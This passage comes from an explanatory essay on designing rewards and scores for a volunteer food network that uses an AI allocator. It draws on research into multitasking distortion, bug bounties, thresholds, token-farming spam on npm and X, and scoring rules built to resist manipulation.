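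After a baseline period, each worker had one round, typically a day, with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and another round with only a letter encouraging hard work. A randomly chosen half of the workers had the bonus round first. Bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

Compared with the letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. But the raw averages show a smaller rise in defects. Workers made 1.2% of all possible mistakes in the letter round and 1.6% in the bonus round, an increase of about a third (p = 0.06). The larger estimate accounts for differences between workers, but it uses logarithms, which require an adjustment for the hours without defects, about a quarter of the total. Hong and colleagues report that the result does not depend on the size of that adjustment. Output minus defects still rose, so whether such a bonus is worthwhile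 depends on how much harm a faulty item does, which is less for a badly packed clock than for a crate of unrefrigerated chicken that can make a family ill.

The workers' usual pay made a large difference. Among those on a flat hourly wage, output rose by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. They were probably already working close to their limit, though the two groups also worked in different factories on different tasks. Volunteers who have never earned anything per shift are more like the flat-wage workers, so effort will probably shift most when an operator first introduces a points scheme.

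Other experiments have often found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues suspect this is because managers in those studies could observe it. One experiment, in one of the same factories, used tasks where managers could observe quality and found no trade-off. They also cite an experiment in which an economics journal paid referees to send their reports on time. The reports came faster, and the quality of the advice to the editor, who knew the referees' names, stayed the same. Only the comments to the authors, who did not know the names, became slightly shorter.

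This suggests an easy safeguard. The committee could look at the unrewarded work without tying rewards or penalties to it. A committee member could ask each newcomer after a month how the first rounds had gone. The committee would have to keep these checks light, given what Herz and Zihlmann found about checks on people who had been working unchecked.

Piece rates even raised quality in one experiment. To explain this, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List propose that workers do not know how closely their employer can monitor them and take a piece rate as a sign that it can do so well, according to Organizations and Markets' *Piece Rates and Multitasking* (2015). Volunteers might similarly assume that a system able to score their shifts would also detect careless work. But they talk to each other, and would probably soon learn what the AI cannot detect.

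### The Python bug bounty

A reward can also change the work of people who are ineligible for it. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) studied this in the community that develops the programming language Python.

In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and the security company HackerOne launched the Internet Bug Bounty, which offered $500 to $5,000 to the first person to report an unknown security flaw. Python's maintainers, the official team that approves changes to its code, were the most active bug reporters, but they did not claim bounties because they judged the reports. Nobody paid for enhancement reports, which propose new features. An outside panel chose Python for the programme without telling the maintainers in advance, so the bounty is unlikely to have been a response to changes in their work.

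To separate the effect of the bounty from a general decline in volunteering, Zhou and colleagues compared Python's maintainers with those of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, which the bounty did not cover. They matched 75 maintainers from each project on their earlier activity and followed them from January 2012 to December 2019. The two groups' reporting had followed similar trends before the bounty. If the trends would have stayed similar without the bounty, the difference between the two groups' changes in reporting is the bounty's effect.

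By this estimate, Python's maintainers filed 48% fewer bug reports and 38% fewer enhancement reports. The averages for all maintainers in the data, before matching, show a smaller drop.

| Reports per maintainer per month | Before the bounty | After |
|---|---|---|
| Python, bugs | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Python, enhancements | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Java, bugs | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Java, enhancements | 0.43 | 0.51 |

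The quality of the maintainers' reports did not change significantly, as measured by length, the share that reviewers accepted as valid, and how often they came with a fix. The maintainers also made fewer changes to the code. Outsiders filed enough extra bug reports to keep the total roughly stable, but few extra enhancement reports, so Python received fewer proposals for new features overall.

Bug reports probably fell because bugs had become harder to find. Python has an automated system, the buildbot, that continually tests the software and produces an error message when something fails. After the bounty began, maintainers filed fewer reports prompted by the buildbot. Since its testing doesn't depend on motivation, the drop suggests that there were fewer bugs to find, which is good for security.

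The fall in enhancement reports is more surprising. In the two-job example, a volunteer who does less of one job has more energy for the other, so maintainers who spent less time on bugs should have proposed more features. Zhou and colleagues think they proposed fewer because they were learning less. A maintainer who tracks down a bug has to read unfamiliar parts of the code, where they can find other things to improve, and they learn much less from reading somebody else's report.

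Several findings support this account. In months when the buildbot produced more errors, maintainers investigated more bugs and also proposed more enhancements. This is stronger evidence than a plain correlation because the number of errors doesn't depend on how much free time a maintainer has. The link was strongest for enhancements to the same or related parts of the code. The maintainers whose bug reports fell most also cut their enhancement reports most. The researchers also surveyed 92 maintainers, of whom 13 replied. Most of the 13 said that what they learned from reporting bugs helped them propose enhancements, and none disagreed, but they were unusually active maintainers.

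Zhou and colleagues also test other explanations. Maintainers resolved fewer reports, so they were not busier dealing with other people's. Reporting also fell among those still signing up to follow new reports, so a loss of interest in Python does not obviously explain the drop. That check is less convincing at ruling out resentment, because a maintainer can follow every report and still dislike doing unpaid the same work that earns a stranger $5,000. The study could not measure motivation directly, and it covers one community and one programme. The estimates held up when the researchers replaced the Java group with maintainers of other Python software that the bounty did not cover.

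The food network could repeat this pattern if it tried to attract newcomers by giving only them points for sorting food. Long-standing volunteers might leave the sorting to the newcomers and stop noticing which shops send spoiled goods or which foods come back unopened. A few months later, the long-standing volunteers would have fewer ideas for improving the rounds, and nobody would connect this with the points. Because such effects are hard to foresee, Zhou and colleagues advise introducing incentives gradually, starting with smaller and less important projects.

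They also see the same risk in automation and cite a study in which doctors who had been using AI to help detect growths in the bowel found fewer when they worked without it. An AI allocator that takes over the rota could cause a similar loss, because whoever used to phone round for volunteers also heard who was ill, who had fallen out with whom and who was about to quit.

### Whether an AI can solve the problem by measuring more

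Multitasking distortion arises because some work goes unmeasured. An AI allocator can measure more of it, because it can read every message, shift note and meeting record, which no committee has time to do. In the worked example, adding training to the score raised the value from 14 to 24. This is some support, but not proof, for the idea that a capable enough AI could remove the distortion by scoring everything.

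But the example has only two jobs. We can add a third, talking to supermarket managers at the back door, which leaves no record. The volunteer again gains 6 per unit on each job, and each pair of jobs competes as before.

| What earns 3 points per unit | Shifts | Training | Talking to shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shifts | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shifts and training | 6 | 6 | 0 |

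Adding training to the score restores training, but the conversations with shops stop altogether because they now compete with two rewarded jobs. With shifts worth 1 and training worth 3 as before, scoring both is better than scoring only shifts unless a unit of talking to shops is worth more than 8, and better than scoring nothing unless that unit is worth more than 4. So a broader score will often improve on a narrow one. The danger is greatest when the job left unscored is essential to the network, and here a single offended manager could cut off a third of the supply.

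Records also vary in how much of the work they capture. An AI can read the long messages one person writes to train a newcomer, but it has no record of the training another person gives while driving. A score based on messages would therefore reward the writing. Reading more messages would make the score more precise, but no better at measuring whether newcomers stay and know what they are doing, which is what the network wants.

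Contributors also have AI, which can make the records less informative. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models workers for whom AI greatly reduces the effort needed for an acceptable result but only slightly reduces the effort needed for a careful one. In an example with invented numbers, a careful handover note takes a volunteer 4 units of effort and always gets a good score, while a perfunctory one takes 2 and gets a good score half the time. If a good score earns a reward worth R in the same units, the volunteer nets R − 4 from a careful note and R/2 − 2 on average from a perfunctory one, so the reward must reach 4 to make care worthwhile. A chatbot then cuts the effort to 3.5 for a careful note and 0.5 for a perfunctory one. The volunteer now nets R − 3.5 or R/2 − 0.5, so the reward must reach 6. Both kinds of note have become easier to write, yet the operator has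 to offer a larger reward for careful ones, which draws more effort away from unscored work. The paper's argument is theoretical, but its key assumption fits studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped the weaker performers most.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows that when objective measures become more accurate, the best contract sometimes gives more weight to subjective ones, which rely on human judgement. This is because accurate measures make the working relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its promise to reward good work that only a person can judge.

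On the factory evidence, an operator would do better to let the AI read widely but attach rewards to very little of what it reads. If the AI reports that nobody has mentioned a newcomer's first round for a month, the committee can ask why without awarding points for mentions. But volunteers may not want an AI reading their private messages, whatever it does with them.

### How strong the reward should be

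Once an operator knows what to reward, it has to set the incentive strength. Luck and error in the score are the standard reason for keeping it low. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people dislike uncertain pay, and the best reward on the measured job becomes:

b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the earlier rule. In the denominator, σ² is the variance of the luck and error in the score, r is how strongly the person dislikes risk, and C₁₁ is how quickly the measured job gets harder as the person does more of it. In the example where shifts and training are worth the same, the best reward without noise is 0.5. If r·σ² is 4, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, and the best reward falls to 0.125.

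The evidence for this prediction is weaker than its prominence in textbooks suggests. The prediction implies that firms in more uncertain settings should use less incentive pay, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds that empirical research has given the idea little support. Also, few volunteers are likely to be very averse to risk when the reward is as small as a packet of coffee.

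Noise still matters to a community because it makes rewards unfair, which the formula leaves out. A volunteer whose supermarket happened to have no surplus all week gets fewer points for the same work. People can tolerate this if the points hardly matter, but they resent it when the reward is large. An AI allocator adds its own errors. The operator can roughly estimate the size of some of these errors by having the AI score the same week several times and comparing the results. This won't reveal a consistent bias, such as low scores for people who write short notes.

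Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that their conclusion doesn't depend on risk. The same weak incentives can be appropriate for a score that involves no luck, if people can raise it by wasting effort. So an operator who suspects that a score is easy to inflate should tie less reward to it, whatever other protections it has.

Very small rewards can also fail for a reason unrelated to how people interpret them. If even the first hour of a job is unpleasant, people won't do any of it unless the reward outweighs the unpleasantness. Suppose that for a volunteer, the unpleasantness of the first hour of scrubbing fridges outweighs its value by 2 units. A reward of 1 unit for that hour wouldn't get them to start, but slightly more than 2 would.

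### Thresholds and tournaments

The committee could give one point per shift, or ten points to everyone who works at least ten shifts in a month. Someone who works exactly ten gets the same number of points either way. But under the second rule, a volunteer who has worked nine shifts by the 25th gains ten points from the next one, while a volunteer who has worked four gains nothing from another because they can't reach ten by the end of the month. A volunteer who has already worked ten also gains no points from another shift.

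Holmstrom and Milgrom rely on their earlier result, which favours the smooth schedule. If a worker can see the results so far and keeps adjusting effort over the period, under their assumptions the best contract is linear, with the same reward for every unit, so the incentive is equally strong on the first day and the last. They consider this model best suited to pay over short periods, such as a month or a quarter.

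The bonus in the Fujian factories combined the two designs, paying nothing below the target and a fixed amount for each unit above it. The researchers set the target so that an average worker would have to try hard to reach it. In the bonus round, 31% of the workers never reached it, so they got no bonus.

Thresholds also magnify scoring errors. If the AI misses one check-in, a volunteer with ten shifts loses one point under the smooth schedule and all ten under the threshold. A threshold gives people just below it a strong reason to manipulate their scores.

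Some situations do call for a threshold. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) studies managers who choose both their effort and how much risk to take, and finds that under general conditions the best contract pays a fixed sum if the return passes a threshold. Volunteers on a food round have no comparable control over risk, so a threshold makes more sense for them when the value of a result jumps at a certain point. For example, a fridge has to be cold enough to keep chicken safe, but giving extra points for each degree below that would encourage volunteers to make it so cold that the lettuce freezes.

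Tournaments reward people for doing better than others. Their one advantage is that shared bad luck cancels out. If snow halves everyone's deliveries, the ranking need not change. The disadvantage is that most people lose. *Rethinking worker motivation* (Asri and Asri, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 2,400 online workers in the United States and India transcribed handwritten Latin texts in three-minute rounds and could stop whenever they liked. All earned a piece rate, and in one condition the best performer in each group of five also got a bonus.

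The extra money lowered total output. The top performers worked harder, but many others quit early after failing to win, and their lost work outweighed the gain. The effect did not differ detectably between men and women or between the two countries. The summary does not give the size of the loss. Strangers typing Latin for pay have little in common with neighbours running a food network, though volunteers can quit just as easily.

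A public leaderboard is a tournament even if the only prize is first place. A further problem in a community is that anyone who trains a newcomer well gains a rival. The Python bounty was also a contest, since only the first person to report a flaw got paid. Zhou and colleagues argue that this kind of reward can intensify competition and so discourage people who aren't eligible for it.

### When to use weak or shared rewards

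Firms often keep individual incentives weak where much of the work is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, where franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. A franchise owner bears the loss if the kitchen wears out or customers stop coming back. An employed manager doesn't, so a large bonus for this month's sales would give the manager a reason to neglect the kitchen and repeat customers. Volunteers are in the same position as the employed manager because they don't own what they look after, and only their goodwill protects it. A strong reward for this month's deliveries would encourage them to give less attention to next year's newcomers and suppliers.

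Individual rewards are especially risky when people divide their time between their own work and shared work. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that people may shift their attention from the team's work, where nobody can tell who did what, to their individual tasks. A group reward avoids this by depending on what the team achieves, so it can cover work that nobody could credit to a particular person.

In the two-job example, a shared reward works well in a small team but does little in a large one. Suppose a team of three receives 3 points for every unit of value it produces and divides them equally. Each member then gains 1 point per unit of their own shifts, which is worth 1 to the network, and 3 points per unit of their own training, which is worth 3. Each chooses about 3.3 units of shifts and 7.3 of training, worth 25.3 per person. That is slightly better than rewarding both jobs separately,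 and the AI never has to score anyone's training. If all 60 volunteers share the reward instead, each gains only a twentieth of a point per unit of shifts, and the value per person is about 16.5, hardly more than the 16 without any reward.

A group reward works as an incentive only in a small team, where each member's effort makes a visible difference to the total. Even there, somebody has to measure the team's results by something other than the sum of its scored tasks, or members will still neglect the unscored ones. A reward shared across the whole network is closer to a thank-you. A summer party for everyone, paid for by the shops, will hardly change how many shifts anybody works, but it won't draw people away from training either.

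These are reasons for the network not to give individual points for shifts. Training and building good relations with shops take up the same evenings as shifts, are probably worth more, and produce little that the AI can score. If the committee wants an incentive for ordinary rounds, it could try a shared reward for teams of three or four, based partly on whether newcomers stay and shops keep donating. Scrubbing the fridges can still earn a substantial individual reward, because with only two cleanings a week, each rewarded at a fixed rate, nobody has a reason to spend every evening on it.

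## Making the score hard to game

Suppose the food-sharing network now rewards only cleaning the fridges and, for teams of three or four, keeping newcomers. Volunteers could still raise both scores without doing more work. Someone could send in the same photograph of a clean fridge twice, or a team could keep listing a newcomer for a month after they quit.

Metric gaming needs a different fix from multitasking distortion. When points go by weight and a volunteer chooses to fetch potatoes for that reason, the effort is distorted but 40 kg of food has still moved, so the committee has to change what it rewards. A volunteer who logs one crate twice is gaming the metric and has moved nothing extra. Rewarding weight may still be reasonable in that case, once double entries are hard to make. The committee can tell the two problems apart more easily by checking whether extra food arrived than by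 guessing at motives, since someone who checks in three times during one shift may want points or may have a failing phone.

Two rules of thumb from the 1970s cover both problems. Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more others will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to measure. Neither law can be used to estimate how much gaming to expect.

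### The price of padding

A small model helps with that. A contributor's score is the sum of real work and padding, and each unit of score earns a reward of b. Padding takes some trouble, which grows as the contributor adds more:

score = real work + padding

cost of padding = ½ × g × padding²

Here g stands for how hard padding is. One more unit of padding brings in b and costs g × padding, so a contributor who cares only about the reward stops when the two are equal:

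padding = b / g

Suppose g is 2 when volunteers write their own shift notes, because inventing a convincing training session takes time and imagination. At b = 1, they pad by 0.5. A chatbot that writes such notes in seconds might cut g to 0.2. Padding would then rise to 5, even though the reward and the volunteers' honesty haven't changed.

The operator can lower the reward, b, to reduce padding, but volunteers will then do less real work too. Suppose raising b by one unit brings one more unit of real work. Each unit of work is worth 1.5 to the network, and the volunteer's effort is a loss equal to half the square of the total work done. If the effort volunteers put into padding also counts as a loss, the best reward is 1.5 × g / (1 + g).

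| | Reward | Extra real work | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding is hard (g = 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Padding is easy (g = 0.2), same reward | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Padding is easy, best reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Even an operator who responds perfectly loses three-quarters of the extra work and still ends up with more padding than before.

People pad their scores by different amounts, so the operator can't correct for padding by subtracting the same number from everyone. At b = 1, a volunteer who does 6 units of real work and finds padding hard scores 6.5, while another who does 4 units and is good with chatbots scores 9 and comes first.

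### Cheating in schools and job-training centres

The model also assumes that everyone pads as soon as they benefit from it, but most people have more scruples. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and school officials in Chicago who had altered pupils' answers on standardised tests. They combined evidence from unexpected swings in a class's scores and suspicious patterns in the pupils' answers. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. This is a minimum because skilful cheating leaves fewer traces.

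The great majority of classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating, even though teachers handled the answer sheets. But cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Jacob and Levitt single out fixed thresholds as especially likely to cause cheating.

People can game a score without breaking any rules. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied a large government job-training programme whose centres earned awards for their results. The centres had some choice in how they reported results and used it to raise their awards. Courty and Marschke found that this practice set back the programme's true goal rather than only changing the paperwork. Managing the numbers takes staff time that could go to helping trainees.

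Teachers and job-centre staff risk their careers by cheating, and a school can't quickly recruit thousands of new teachers even when cheating is rewarded. An online community that offers rewards to anyone who signs up lacks both protections.

### The tea protocol

Max Howell, who wrote the popular open-source tool Homebrew and made nothing from it, founded tea with Timothy Lewis to pay people who maintain open-source software. Rewards rose with an automatic score called teaRank. Programmers build software from packages that other people have published, and each package lists the others it depends on. According to *what happened to tea* (2026), the designers modelled teaRank on PageRank, Google's way of ranking a web page by the links that point to it. A package that many others depended on got a high score.

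This was quite a sensible description of open-source software in 2023. Nobody had a reason to invent a dependency, so a package with thousands of dependents was probably useful. But registering a package name is free, and adding a dependency takes one line in a file. Anyone who wanted a high score could publish a thousand empty packages that depended on one another, so g in the model was close to zero.

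In February 2024, tea opened a trial version in which participants earned points that would convert to tokens at launch. The spam began at once. Some people tried to claim other people's projects by proposing to add tea's registration file to them. Others published junk on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, where new publications rose to more than seven times their normal daily volume.

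AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* compares the 15,000 junk packages another security company had reported in April 2024 with the more than 150,000 AWS had found by 12 November 2025. These figures show what each team had detected by then, though AWS describes the difference as exponential growth. *Spilling the Tea* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025) examined all 3.9 million packages that were on npm in March 2025 and already counted up to 207,101 that were probably tea spam.

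Wyss and colleagues classed a package as likely spam if it dated from 2024 or later, had no more than 350 downloads a week, and either contained tea's registration file or depended on other spam. Automatic crawlers alone can produce 350 downloads a week, so a package below that level may have no human users. Of the 50,953 packages registered to earn tokens, 98.6% met these criteria. The scheme had mostly failed to attract the people it was for, since only seven registered packages had more than 100,000 downloads a week.

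The designers had expected some of this. According to Wyss and colleagues, teaRank used a logarithmic scale, so each further dependent added less to a package's score. It also capped how much influence a package could pass on to the packages it depended on, and monitored for sudden growth in the number of dependents. A farmer could overcome the logarithmic scale by registering more packages, and might avoid detection by publishing them at a steady, natural-looking pace.

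In November 2025, tea stopped distributing rewards for the affected period and promised new rules against spam. By then a security alliance had labelled the packages as malicious, and *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* (Burckhardt, 2025) reports that they were removed from npm. Burckhardt's company had been tracking the same activity for nearly two years, so ignorance does not explain why the rewards ran for so long. Tea sold tokens to the public in September 2025, but trading did not open until June 2026, and the price fell by 75% in the first official hour. The fall has probably done as much as any rule to make farming pointless, but it also made the reward worth far less to real maintainers.

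Most of the burden fell on the package collections, which had to store, scan and remove the junk even though they had no relationship with tea. An operator has less reason to act quickly against gaming of its score when the harm falls on others.

### Kaito's Yaps

An AI that reads contributions might do better than a formula that counts links. Kaito, a company that tracks discussion of cryptocurrencies, tried this on the social network X. It awarded points, called Yaps, to people who posted about crypto, and ranked them on leaderboards that carried rewards. Lombard's *Kaito Yappers*, a guide from a crypto project that used the system, explains that AI analysed the content of posts and the network of people who responded to them. Kaito's guidance put quality above quantity, and according to ChainCatcher, Kaito used large language models to filter out spam and reward insight.

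People soon found ways around this. Blockworks reported early on that some accounts claimed to have earned hundreds of Yaps from meaningless comments. The research firm Four Pillars describes greetings written by AI and groups that sold engagement. Both parts of the score were easy to inflate, since a chatbot could write the posts and a paid group could engage with them.

On 15 January 2026, X banned apps that reward people for posting and cut off their access to its data. Its head of product blamed them for a flood of "AI slop & reply spam", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). Kaito, which ran one of these apps, closed Yaps and the leaderboards that paid rewards, and announced a replacement closer to ordinary marketing. Its founder, Yu Hu, said the company had spent a year trying tighter eligibility, higher thresholds, filters on people's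 social and financial records, and different reward designs, but low quality and spam largely remained. Hu also blamed changes to X's algorithm and rival schemes with looser standards. Kaito had a reason to spread the blame, but the point about rivals is fair, because a strict scheme can't by itself keep spam off a platform where other schemes also reward posts.

The ban removed one source of rewards for padding. But *The Year of Slop* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) points out that X still pays accounts that attract engagement. People can still automate the posts that attract it.

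We can't measure the effect of the rewards in either story, because nobody observed the same network without them. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It analysed 574,829 users of Farcaster, a smaller social network with many competing token schemes, and estimated how their behaviour changed after they received tokens. Rewards handed out by an algorithm led people to post more, but did little to improve the quality of their posts and sometimes lowered it. People who repeatedly received these rewards shifted towards posts that got quick reactions and away from posts that others would share. Much of this may be honest effort to earn the rewards, so the study doesn't show how much of the extra posting was gaming.

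### Scoring rules that expect gaming

If an AI learns to score from records made before the rewards began, it gives the most weight to whatever best predicted good work then, even if that is the easiest thing to fake. Björkegren and colleagues built a method that learns how easily people can change each behaviour before it sets the weights, and tested it with real money in Kenya. An early version was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), but the current title makes the weaker claim of "robust".

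The participants were adults in Nairobi who owned a smartphone and installed an app that recorded how they used it. In some weeks they had nothing to do, which showed their natural behaviour. In others they received a random reward for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 cents) for each text sent in the evening. The researchers could then estimate the difficulty of each behaviour with a formula that matches the padding model:

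behaviour under the rule = natural behaviour + reward per unit / difficulty

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) lists the estimates in its appendix. Dividing one cent by each estimate gives roughly how much an average participant would add in a week if paid one cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated difficulty | Extra units for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
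| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person texted | 5.45 | 0.18 |
| Different person who texts you | 6.04 | 0.17 |

Getting other people to call is harder than calling them, but received texts were almost as easy to inflate as sent ones, presumably because friends reply. Counting different people instead of messages made a far larger difference, though partly because everyone has fewer contacts than messages.

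In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The app scored some with a standard rule and others with the robust rule, which picks the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them. The researchers also varied whether people saw the formula. When people saw it, the standard rule performed 23% worse and the robust rule 9.3% worse. The standard errors are large (5.9 and 4.2 percentage points), but the robust rule's advantage is reasonably clear.

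The appendix also has a cheaper version, in which the difficulty estimates come from asking people hypothetical questions. These are the typical errors that the researchers' model predicts when the app guesses income, in dollars:

| Scoring rule | Formula secret | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.57 | 3.88 |
| Robust, difficulty from a survey | 3.58 | 3.64 |
| Robust, difficulty from experiments | 3.58 | 3.59 |

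The robust rule has almost no downside if nobody games it, and the survey provides about four-fifths of the benefit. When the app was used to predict intelligence, however, the three rules performed almost the same. A volunteer committee that can't run 19 weeks of randomised rewards can still ask ten members how they would inflate each number and how long it would take.

Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the method could do much worse than an ordinary rule if its assumptions about how people respond are wrong. Its estimates can also go out of date. The experiment was under way in 2019, when people had to type the texts themselves. An operator who measured the difficulty of writing shift notes that year would now be relying on a figure from before chatbots could write them.

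Each time the AI is retrained on fresh data, it corrects only for the latest tricks, and repeated retraining may never settle on a rule or may settle on a poor one. Frankel and Kartik show in *Improving Information* why an operator may do better by deliberately giving the data less weight than seems best. With a low weight, people manipulate less and the data become more informative. An AI that retrains every month will then raise the weight because the data are more informative, which brings the manipulation back. The operator therefore has to commit to the low weight.

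### Writing for the machine

People also change what they show an AI even when they don't know its rule. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) compared how people present themselves to AI and human assessors, for instance when applying for a job. People facing an AI tried to look more analytical and less intuitive because they believed an AI values analysis most. The research included twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025).

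This makes the score less informative, though it isn't gaming in the strict sense, since it may not raise anyone's score. In the food network, a volunteer who knows that an AI reads the shift notes might report kilograms and times and leave out that the woman at number 14 seemed confused and had not eaten. If everyone does this, the notes also become more alike, and the AI has less information for telling good work from ordinary work. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies be open about what the AI assesses and check regularly whether candidates are becoming more uniform. Openness should help where people have guessed wrongly about what the AI rewards, but it may make the problem worse where the AI really does reward numbers.

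A more basic problem is that when an AI scores people on their own writing, the person who wants the score also supplies the evidence. Language models acting as judges can respond to features of a text unrelated to its quality, and some people will write to exploit that. Better models may be harder to fool, but an operator should not rely heavily on that. It is safer to base the reward on evidence the contributor did not write, such as a shop's own record of the pick-up.

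### Signals that are expensive to fake

A good measure is easy to meet for someone who did the work and hard for someone who didn't. Confirmation by another person often qualifies. A supermarket manager can confirm a pick-up in two seconds by tapping a button, but a volunteer who never came would have to persuade the manager to lie. In the tea case, a dependency was supposed to be a kind of confirmation by another programmer, but the farmers also owned the packages that provided it. Confirmation is useful only if the people giving it gain nothing by doing so and the contributor can't invent them.

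Wyss and colleagues suggest comparing several measures, such as dependents, downloads and signs of interest in the project's code. People have faked downloads on npm as well, but it is harder to fake every measure in believable proportions. For the network, the kilograms in the log should roughly match what the church hall receives and what households collect. To hide a crate logged twice, a volunteer would also have to alter the hall's and the households' records, which belong to other people.

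Fees and deposits also make padding expensive. Even a ten-cent fee per package would have added $15,000 to the cost of publishing 150,000 packages. Four Pillars similarly proposed that Yaps participants put their own money at stake. Such charges suit a market better than a charity, because asking an unpaid volunteer for a deposit before a shift would be insulting and would exclude people who are short of money, some of whom probably also receive the food.

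### Keeping the rule secret

Operators often hide the formula or change it from time to time so that people can't game it. In the Kenyan study, hiding a standard rule prevented a 23% loss of performance, which suggests that secrecy helps to some extent. But participants had only a week at a time to work out the rule, and the researchers made sure that nobody who had seen a formula later faced the secret version for the same outcome. Sixty volunteers who compare points every Saturday would work out the formula much faster.

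Secrecy also hides only the details of a scoring rule. The exact formula for teaRank was never public, but everybody knew that more dependents meant a higher score, which was all a farmer needed to know. People who work out a hidden rule gain an advantage over more trusting colleagues, and the operator may not notice until many rewards have gone to the wrong people. Everyone else has to guess what the AI scores highly, as Goergen's participants did.

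Hiding the rule makes it hard to ask volunteers to trust an AI, and it conflicts with the openness that some operators owe contributors by law. An operator can avoid much of this conflict by publishing what counts and keeping secret only which cases it will check. A volunteer who knows that someone will phone five randomly chosen households this month can prepare only by delivering the food. The robust rule also helps, because it lost much less when people saw the formula.

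### Paying later and auditing first

Delaying a reward gives the operator time to discover padding but doesn't deter it by itself. People farmed tea points for nearly two years although they couldn't trade the token yet. They could wait because publishing junk took almost no money or effort. But because nobody had converted the points into tokens, tea could still stop distributing rewards, which would have been much harder after paying out.

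The padding model shows how much checking a delay has to allow for. If the operator finds and cancels a share q of all padding before paying, the contributor pads by:

padding = (1 − q) × b / g

After the chatbot has cut g to 0.2, the operator would have to find 90% of the padding to bring g back to 0.5, which no committee of volunteers will manage. With a penalty, the operator can find much less. If checks find only 20% of the padding but deduct four extra points for each unit found, a contributor can expect to gain 0.8 points and lose 0.8 points per unit of padding, and so has no reason to pad.

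Penalties will hit some innocent people. Jacob and Levitt's method held up well when Chicago retested classes under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes it had flagged, while other classes with large gains kept them. But the method was used only to identify suspects, and the retest then checked them. Wyss and colleagues likewise found signs that distinguished spam from legitimate packages as groups but could not reliably classify individual packages. Only 2.7% of likely spam packages had a unique arrangement of files, compared with 73.6% of likely legitimate ones, so a rule that punished every package without a unique arrangement would have hit about a quarter of the likely legitimate ones. An AI can flag cases for review, but a person should check them before anyone loses points. Spot checks by a jury of members can serve the same purpose.

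An operator can also audit the score as a whole. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke compare how closely a measure follows the true goal before and after it starts to earn rewards. If the link weakens, people are probably gaming the measure. For this test, the operator needs a record of the true goal that doesn't affect anyone's rewards, and has to start collecting it before the first reward. The test can't distinguish gaming from honest redirection, because a rush for potatoes would weaken the link between weight and usefulness, as would double entries.

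Checking can also discourage motivated people, as Herz and Zihlmann found. In a group of 60 people with a few packets of coffee at stake, the committee may lose less by tolerating some padding than by checking for it.

### Identity checks and limits

Some gaming depends on one person pretending to be many. Wyss and colleagues traced the likely tea spam to 5,442 accounts, most of them in rings whose packages depended on one another, the largest with 408 accounts. By May 2026, according to its own filing in Blockworks' *Tea Protocol*, tea had added identity checks and a search for accounts that seemed to belong to the same person. It also planned to tie rewards to the cryptographic keys that many programmers already use to sign their work.

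Identity checks limit how many accounts a person can have, but not how much each account can inflate its score. According to Burckhardt, about a dozen accounts published the 150,000 packages that caused the alarm in November 2025, and a dozen real people with passports could have done the same. A limit of one new package a day per account would have been more effective, because a dozen accounts could then have published fewer than 9,000 in two years. But without identity checks, the farmers could have got around that limit by opening more accounts, so both defences are needed.

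X's Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, now accepts notes from AI programs as well as people. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), an AI writer must pass three quality checks on its 50 most recent notes before it gains full entry. After that, the number of notes it may submit depends on how its earlier ones turned out. Under such a rule a new account is worth little, so a writer has reason to protect an old one with a good record. The same rule would slow down honest newcomers, which would be harder on a person who has just joined a community than on an AI program.

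Open-source projects have to weigh identity checks carefully, because many contributors use pseudonyms and some have good reasons for it. The food network hardly needs such checks, since its members know one another by sight. It would still be useful to limit rewards to two fridge cleanings a week, with a fixed reward for each. Then no one could gain more than two rewards a week by cheating, and whoever opens the fridge next will see whether it is clean.

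## Assigning tasks among people

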